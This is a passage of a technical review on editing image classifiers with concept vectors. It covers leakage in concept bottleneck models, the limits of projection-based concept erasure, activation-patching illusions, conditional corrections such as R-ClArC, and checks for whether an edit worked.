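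In the example of cars and brightness, the difference-of-means vector detected cars less accurately than the separating vector (84% against 95%). If the library also contained a vector for brightness, say (1, 1), the final layer could reconstruct the better detector by giving brightness a negative weight. But someone inspecting the weights might delete that weight, since brightness has nothing to do with cars, and accuracy would fall back to 84% at best. With separating vectors, the car score already includes the correction, so the weights are easier to edit.

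### How a deleted concept can still act

The main objection to these edits is that the remaining scores may contain information about the deleted concept. In a post-hoc model this follows from the arithmetic. Suppose all concept vectors have length one and a dog shifts the activations by d. The dog then changes the score for "table" by

Σᵢ wᵢ (cᵢ · d)

and deleting the weight for "dog" removes only one term of this sum. If the vector for "fur" has a dot product of 0.6 with d and a weight of 0.5, the dog still adds 0.3 to the score. Rescaling the remaining weights would make this larger. A projection that removes d from the activations would bring the whole sum to zero.

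A fur score that responds to dogs can be correct, since dogs have fur. Information leakage is a narrower problem, in which a concept score contains information that the true value of the concept doesn't. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, demonstrate it with two concepts and a class that is present if at least one of them is. A network trained on the concepts and the class together can give the first concept a score of 0.1 when both are absent and 0.4 when only the second is present (the numbers are illustrative). Both scores round to "absent", so the network appears to recognise the first concept perfectly. But the exact score also reveals whether the second concept is present, so the classifier still uses that information after someone deletes the second concept's weight.

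In post-hoc and label-free models, the concept vectors are fixed before the final layer is fitted, so training that layer can't add extra information to the scores, though the scores can still contain it. Oikarinen and colleagues' ImageNet model computes 4,505 scores from 2,048 activations, so a deleted score can normally be calculated exactly from the others. The small number of weights per class limits how much of this information the final layer can use.

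The hybrid model's residual is a more obvious route, because it works on the full activations. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts such bypasses as a direct form of leakage. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say the residual may retain the spurious concept, and they attribute the smaller gains in their MetaShift tests to this. In their user study, however, editing helped the hybrid model almost as much as the model without a residual, by 9.4 points compared with 9.9. The residual can therefore weaken an edit, but it doesn't always. Removing it avoids the problem but loses the accuracy it restored.

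### Replies to the objection

One remedy for leakage is to round every concept score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the final layer. Parisini and colleagues regard leakage as impossible by definition if the concepts were also learned independently of the class. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this rounding an ad hoc restriction on the information. Rounding also discards useful differences of degree, and it doesn't prevent "fur" from being a proxy for "dog".

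Another approach, described in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025), gives the extra information its own path by adding unnamed concepts or a side channel from the image. The named scores then no longer have to carry all the information, which may make them cleaner. But this doesn't solve the problem for editing, because a deleted concept can still affect the prediction through the new path.

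Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, accept that deleting a concept is not enough, because it leaves traces in other concepts and can make a model that relied heavily on the deleted concept unable to do its task. Their method, CBDebug, uses the scores of the deleted concepts to decide how much each training image counts. It trains a small classifier to distinguish real pairs of concept scores and class labels from pairs with shuffled labels. If the classifier estimates probability p that an image's pair is shuffled, the image gets the weight p / (1 − p). A waterbird on a beach, which fits the spurious pattern, gets a low weight, and a waterbird on grass gets a high one.

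CBDebug also alters images that fit the pattern, for instance by mixing in a picture of bamboo, and then retrains both the concept scores and the final layer. Across post-hoc bottlenecks and a second type of model, it improved accuracy on the worst-performing group by up to 26% over the original model. This addresses the objection better than deletion does, but it requires the training data and retraining, which the simple edit avoids.

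*Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead approximates the model that would have resulted from training without the deleted concepts. This should help the remaining weights adjust to the deletion. It would not by itself prevent the model from relying on a correlated concept, because a model trained without "dog" could also learn to rely on "fur".

### Measuring leakage

High accuracy on the concepts does not rule out leakage, so several groups have proposed ways to measure it. Parisini and colleagues use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Their concepts-task score measures how much more information a concept score contains about the class than the concept's true value does. Their interconcept score makes the same comparison for pairs of concepts. Both measures predicted how models behaved when people corrected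 individual concept scores. One cause of leakage they identified is an incomplete set of concepts, a particular concern for a small library.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compares how well learned and true concept values predict the class, starting with the concepts least correlated with the class. If the learned scores for irrelevant concepts predict the class well, they must contain information beyond the concepts themselves. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) tests another information-based measure of this leakage, mainly on synthetic data, and finds that its stability depends on the classifier used to estimate it.

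These comparisons need the true concept values, which people who use post-hoc or label-free models often lack. A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports concepts-task leakage of 0.0523 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model, 0.1084 for a probabilistic version, and 0.0017 for a design called ECBM. ECBM's leakage is low because it predicts the class from the image and not from its concepts, so deleting a concept may not change the prediction. After an edit, it is therefore more informative to add the dog to test pictures, or remove it, and check whether the score for "table" still changes.

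## Why a prediction rule can survive an edit or take valid ones with it

The case for editing a classifier with a concept vector depends on four premises:

1. The activations at the chosen layer separate images with the concept from images without it.
2. The vector represents the concept.
3. The classifier's output depends on the vector.
4. Changing the activations or weights along the vector alters the prediction rule in all the intended cases and in no others.

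A linear classifier's accuracy on new images is evidence that the model's activations separate images with the concept from images without it. Whether the classifier's vector represents the concept is less certain, because noise and features that accompany the concept can turn the vector away from the signal direction. Moving activations a finite distance along the vector and altering the images can show whether the output depends on the concept. Even if the activations separate, the vector represents the concept, and the output depends on it, an edit can still fail. The rule may survive because the concept affects the prediction in more than one way, or the edit may remove valid rules because other classes need the same concept.

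### Concepts that survive a projection

Suppose a layer has two activations. Snow on the ground raises the first by 2, falling snow raises the second by 2, and pictures without snow stay at (0, 0). A later layer computes a snow score, ReLU(a₁) + ReLU(a₂). If the two kinds of snow are equally common, the difference-of-means vector is (1, 1), which becomes v = (0.71, 0.71) when scaled to length one. The first three premises hold because a straight line separates the snowy pictures from the others, v points along the average of the two signal directions, and a small step along v raises every snowy picture's score.

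P-ClArC, the projection method, sets each picture's value along v to that of an average picture without snow, which here is zero.

| Picture | Activations before | Snow score before | Activations after | Snow score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No snow | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Snow on the ground | (2, 0) | 2 | (1, −1) | 1 |
| Falling snow | (0, 2) | 2 | (−1, 1) | 1 |

Half the snow score survives the edit, but the usual check, logistic regression, would miss it. After the projection, both activations have a mean of 0 in both sets of pictures, but each has a variance of 1 in the snowy pictures and 0 in the others. Because the means are equal, logistic regression would give both activations a weight of zero, by the theorem behind LEACE, which *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) restates. A hand-placed threshold on one activation could still detect one kind of snow. The later layer separates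 the two sets perfectly because its ReLU steps respond to a high value on either activation.

The remedy is to remove one vector for each kind of snow. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, give a formula for removing several vectors at once. With the vectors as the columns of a matrix V, the edit is

g(a) = a − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ(a − z)

where z is again the mean activation without the concept. In the example this erases everything, since the layer has only two dimensions, but in a layer with 512 channels it would cost two dimensions out of 512. The harder part is knowing how many forms the concept takes. Pfau and colleagues found that adding a texture to different garments moved the activations in different directions, so the problem is a realistic one.

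Another option is to remove non-linear traces directly. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) found that non-linear classifiers could still partly recover a concept after earlier erasure methods, including non-linear ones. The paper's method trains a series of small networks to reduce a general measure of statistical dependence between the activations and the concept, while keeping information about the task. In tests on language models, the models lost some task accuracy as the erasure progressed, but they lost less if they already represented the concept and the task more separately. In an image classifier, the later layers would probably need retraining to work with the new activations.

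Information about a concept can also bypass the edit. In a ResNet, it can travel through a skip connection, and in a vision transformer, attention may already have copied it to other positions.

### When the vector mixes the concept with valid features

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a projection can damage a classifier even under favourable conditions. They assume that the concept and the task have separate activations, that the concept's activations alone separate the two example sets perfectly, and that the task's activations also predict the concept for the examples nearest the boundary. Under these conditions, a linear classifier that maximises its margin (the distance from the boundary to the nearest example) also gives weight to the task's activations, even though this cannot improve its accuracy.

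For example, let the first activation measure a watermark and the second the shape of a truck. The training pictures have four kinds of activations:

- (1, 1), a truck with a faint watermark
- (−1, −1), no truck and no watermark
- (3, −1), no truck but a bold watermark
- (−3, 1), a truck and very clearly no watermark

The sign of the first activation, a₁, identifies every watermark with a margin of 1. Along (0.71, 0.71), all four kinds are 1.41 from the boundary, so a support vector machine would select that direction instead. Projecting it out replaces the second activation, a₂, with (a₂ − a₁)/2. Suppose the original classifier recognised trucks by the sign of a₂ alone. After the edit, its output also depends on the watermark, so a truck with a bold watermark, (3, 1), gets a value of −1 and the wrong label.

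The theorem concerns iterative null-space projection (INLP), which fits a linear classifier, projects out its vector and repeats. Kumar and colleagues show that the first projection either mixes the two kinds of features or damages only the task's features, and later projections cannot undo this. Enough projections can erase all the information in the activations. Because the damage starts with the first projection, the result also matters for methods that project only once along a separating vector, as P-ClArC can.

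Their experiments used text and did not require the theorem's assumptions to hold. They trained classifiers on examples that all had the same value of the concept, so that the classifiers would not use it. Removing the concept correctly should have left these classifiers unchanged. On MultiNLI, where the task was to detect contradictions between sentences and the concept was negation words, INLP eventually reduced accuracy to chance level unless the concept and the label were uncorrelated. On two collections of tweets, with the author's gender or race as the concept, accuracy fell below 60%.

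Stopping the removal early did not avoid the problem. In an artificial dataset, Kumar and colleagues could change the concept in a sentence and measure the effect on the prediction. When the concept and label agreed in 80% of examples, the classifier's accuracy began to drop after about seven projections. By then, changing the concept altered the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before the removal began.

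Similar failures have been found in adversarial removal, which trains a network so that a second classifier cannot detect the concept. Two versions of the activations can be equally hard for the second classifier to read, even though only one is free of the concept. Training favours the version that still contains the concept if it gives a larger margin on the task.

### Replies to the projection result

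One alternative to fitting a classifier is to use the difference-of-means vector. If the four kinds of pictures in the truck example are equally common, this vector points exactly along (1, 0), and removing it does no harm. But if 90% of the pictures with watermarks show trucks and 90% of the pictures without watermarks don't, the vector points along (1.2, 0.8), which is 34 degrees off. The support vector machine's direction is the same in both cases because it depends on where the examples nearest the boundary are, not on how common each kind of picture is.

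*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLICE, which makes the activations uncorrelated with the concept while leaving their covariance with the task label unchanged. Among the linear edits that do both, it chooses the one that changes the activations least. The concept and the label must not covary with the activations in the same direction, because SPLICE would then have to both remove and preserve that direction.

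In the 90% version of the truck example, these conditions fully determine the edit. The classifier's truck score becomes 1.67a₂ − 1.11a₁, which is right for all four kinds of training pictures, but the truck with the bold watermark still gets −1.67. This happens because trucks and watermarks occur together so often that a truck's shape predicts a watermark. An edit that removes every linear trace of the watermark therefore has to change the shape activation, even though the shape is valid evidence. A better formula cannot avoid this conflict, but balancing the pictures used to compute the edit does.

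Holstege and colleagues also prove that their extra protection makes no difference if someone refits the final linear layer without a penalty on its weights. All methods that remove the same directions then give the same predictions. The protection can help when the later layers stay frozen, as they do in P-ClArC.

Kumar and colleagues suggest training on pairs of examples that differ only in the concept. Such pairs are hard to make for many concepts in text, because nobody knows which words to change, but a watermark is easy to paste onto a photograph. The difference between the two photographs does not depend on how often watermarks and trucks occur together.

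### Changing the output by an unusual route

An edit can also produce the right output without changing the mechanism the network normally uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with activation patching, which runs a network on one input while copying in some of its activations from a run on another. Patching along a direction copies only the component of the activations along that direction.

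Their simplest network turns a number x into the activations (x, 0, x) and outputs 2a₂ + a₃, which equals x. The first activation never affects the output. The second could, but it is zero for every input, so the third determines the output. Suppose the input is 1 and someone patches along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) from a run with input 5. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5, as if the input had been 5, even though the third activation is still 1. The patch used a difference in the first activation, which has no effect on the output, to make the second nonzero.

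Makelov and colleagues report a similar effect in the language model GPT-2 Small. In their sentences, two people go somewhere, one gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. They used Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which learns a direction by optimising the effect of patching it. In one layer, patching the learned direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, while patching the whole layer slightly increased that preference. When they dropped the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, patching removed only 13.5% of the preference.

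They also show that patching one direction is approximately equivalent to a rank-one weight edit, which may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where tracing had not found them. Santurkar and colleagues' edit is also rank-one, but its target values are ones the original network produces for ordinary roads or wheels. This makes an unnatural output less likely, although the detecting vector may still respond to some aspect of snow that the network never used.

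In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom helped develop DAS, argue that the test for an illusion also rejects sound directions. In the simple network, the direction (0, 0, 1) carries the signal. Only its component (0, 0.4, 0.2) can affect the output, and patching with that component gives 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the intended change.

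This result depends on leaving the component at its reduced length. Scaling it to length one, as patching along a direction requires, gives an output of 5, although Wu and colleagues expected scaling to increase the loss. The misleading direction passes in the same way, because its effective component points in the same direction. This network has only one output, so it cannot show whether the test separates sound directions from misleading ones.

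Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. Patching the learned direction changed the model's answer in only about 4% of cases, compared with about 70% for a direction in the model's main stream of activations. They point out that lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would remove about half the preference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to an answer, so it matters if one of them shifts the preference by about half. More fundamentally, Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about how networks represent information.

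Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose using the effect of copying the whole activation vector as a reference. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of the vector's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts move the output in the opposite direction. They compared training objectives for DAS just before the output of fourteen language models. The usual objective, which rewards ever larger effects, produced directions whose effects far exceeded that of the whole. Training the directions to match the effect of the whole instead removed most of the excess.

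The GPT-2 direction of Makelov and colleagues fails this comparison, with 46.7% against −8% for the whole layer. However, the misleading direction in their simple network passes, because patching all three activations also gives 5. A direction that they consider sound also exceeds its reference, with 140.7% against 123.6%. Exceeding the reference is therefore a reason to investigate a direction, but it does not settle whether the direction is misleading.

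These experiments all concern language models, but the comparison is easy to make in VGG16. Copying all of a layer's activations from a snowy version of a picture gives exactly that version's scores. If a step along the snow vector changes a score more than adding snow to the picture does, the extra change comes from the step rather than from how the network processes snow.

### Snow on a school bus and snow under skis

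An edit unavoidably damages valid rules when the same concept causes errors on one class and helps the classifier recognize another. Snow is incidental to a school bus but informative for "ski". Suppose snow adds 1.0 to the score for "snowplow" in a picture of a bus, so "snowplow" scores 1.4 and "school bus" scores 1.0. In a picture of skis, snow adds 1.0 to the score for "ski", which reaches 1.5 against 1.2 for the next class. Removing snow's contribution lowers "snowplow" to 0.4, which corrects the first prediction, but it also lowers "ski" to 0.5, which makes the second prediction wrong.

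An edit that removes a share α of snow's influence corrects the bus prediction only if 1.4 − α is less than 1.0, so α must be above 0.4. It keeps the skis prediction correct only if 1.5 − α is more than 1.2, which requires α to be below 0.3, so no value of α does both.

If snow produces the same activations on a road and on a ski slope, even a more complicated operation on them must return the same output for both. Editing a later layer may work better if its activations for snow also reflect the surroundings. In a final layer with named concepts, one could delete the weight from snow to "snowplow" and keep the one to "ski", but pictures of real snowplows would then lose valid evidence.

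In a check on 246 snowy images, Santurkar and colleagues found a net loss of three correct answers. This does not settle the question, because they selected images that contained snow, whether or not the classifier needed the snow to recognise them.

### Editing only when a condition holds

Bareeva and colleagues avoid the conflict by deciding for each image whether to edit. Their method, reactive ClArC (R-ClArC), first runs the classifier normally. If a condition holds, it repeats the later part of the computation with P-ClArC's projection applied. Otherwise, it keeps the original prediction. The condition can be, for example, that the artifact accompanies the predicted class in the training data, or that a separate classifier detects the artifact. Because the condition can use information that the edited layer lacks, such as the first prediction, the same snow activations can lead to different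 outcomes. For example, the edit could run only when the first prediction is "snowplow", so images correctly classified as skis would keep their predictions.

They first checked whether artifact-free images differ along the artifact's vector, since P-ClArC assumes they do not. The ResNet18 they tested was trained on computer-drawn birds. They had pasted a green box into a third of one class's training pictures and relabelled those pictures as the other class. Pictures of that other class without the box also had high values along the box's vector. P-ClArC therefore raised accuracy on pictures with the box from 12.1% to 100% but lowered accuracy on pictures without it from 98.8% to 40.1%.

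Conditioning the edit on the predicted class did not help, because this applied the edit to the birds that the projection damaged. With the artifact detector, accuracy was 97.0% on images with the box and 97.6% on images without it.

For the skin-lesion collection ISIC2019, the researchers corrected for band-aids, skin markers and light reflections together. Each table cell gives accuracy first on images without these artifacts, then on images with an added reflection.

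| Network | No correction | P-ClArC | Class condition | Artifact condition | Both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 83.3 / 50.1 | 61.0 / 45.1 | 83.3 / 59.5 | 83.0 / 46.2 | 83.0 / 50.3 |
| VGG16 | 79.5 / 20.1 | 63.8 / 56.8 | 78.2 / 47.7 | 79.2 / 27.6 | 79.2 / 27.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3 / 57.9 | 51.5 / 51.7 | 78.6 / 65.7 | 83.5 / 59.8 | 84.4 / 63.0 |

P-ClArC lowered accuracy on images without artifacts by 16 to 34 percentage points, while the version with both conditions lowered it by less than one. On images with reflections, that version did better than P-ClArC for ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0. For VGG16, it raised accuracy only to 27.4%, compared with 56.8% for P-ClArC, probably because the detector missed many reflections and the edit did not run on those images. The class condition alone gave a better balance between the two kinds of images for VGG16 and ResNet18,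 but it lowered EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on images without artifacts by almost seven points.

High accuracy on those images can also mean that the edit did very little. In a VGG16 trained on the birds with the green box, the class condition left accuracy unchanged, at 98.8% without the box and 27.3% with it. Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions can fail to trigger a needed correction. When the edit does run, it can still damage valid features in that image, and removing one direction may not end the model's dependence on the artifact.

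### Which check detects which failure

An edit can pass one of these checks and fail another, so each possible failure needs its own.

| Possible failure | Check after the edit | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The edit favours the target class instead of changing the rule | Images of other classes that contain the concept | Accuracy improves only for the target class |
| The classifier still relies on the concept | Paired images with and without the concept | The scores still differ within a pair where they should not |
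| The layer still contains the concept | Non-linear classifiers fitted to the edited activations | They detect the concept better than guessing the commoner label |
| The vector works by an unusual route | Copying all the layer's activations within a pair | A step along the vector changes the score more than the copy does |
| The edit damages valid rules | Clean images in which the concept is valid evidence | Correct predictions become wrong |

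Paired images test the class scores directly, so they are the best evidence of whether the rule survived. The pairs should include forms of the concept the edit did not use, such as falling snow if the exemplar showed snow on a road. For a class like "ski", the scores should still change when someone removes the snow.

Non-linear classifiers can find what a linear one misses, but testing with only one type may not be enough. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) used three types to look for erased concepts in text. On one dataset, where guessing would give 50.1%, a small neural network reached 52.9% and a nearest-neighbour method 57.3%. Testing with the neural network alone would have made the erasure look more complete than it was.

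Finding the concept in the activations does not prove that the classifier still uses it. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) tested methods for making a ResNet-18 forget one of ten image classes. Several methods reduced accuracy on that class to zero, but a linear classifier could still recover the class from the activations. The remaining information might be harmless until someone retrains the final layer, which could then start using it again.

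Kumar and colleagues also recommend testing the removal method on a classifier that does not use the concept. A good method should not make that classifier depend on it. For the classifier to be corrected, they propose a score based on examples that break the spurious association. The score is |1 − A/A*|, where A is the classifier's accuracy on these examples and A* is the accuracy of a classifier that ignores the concept. If A is 60% and A* is 80%, the score is 0.25. A successful edit should bring it close to zero.

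Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interventions on a network often affect several behaviours and work inconsistently on similar inputs. They call for clear criteria of success and failure. For a concept edit, this means deciding beforehand how many new errors are acceptable on images that validly contain the concept, and collecting enough of those images to detect such errors. Even if an edit causes no new errors on 60 of these images, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of new errors is about 5%.
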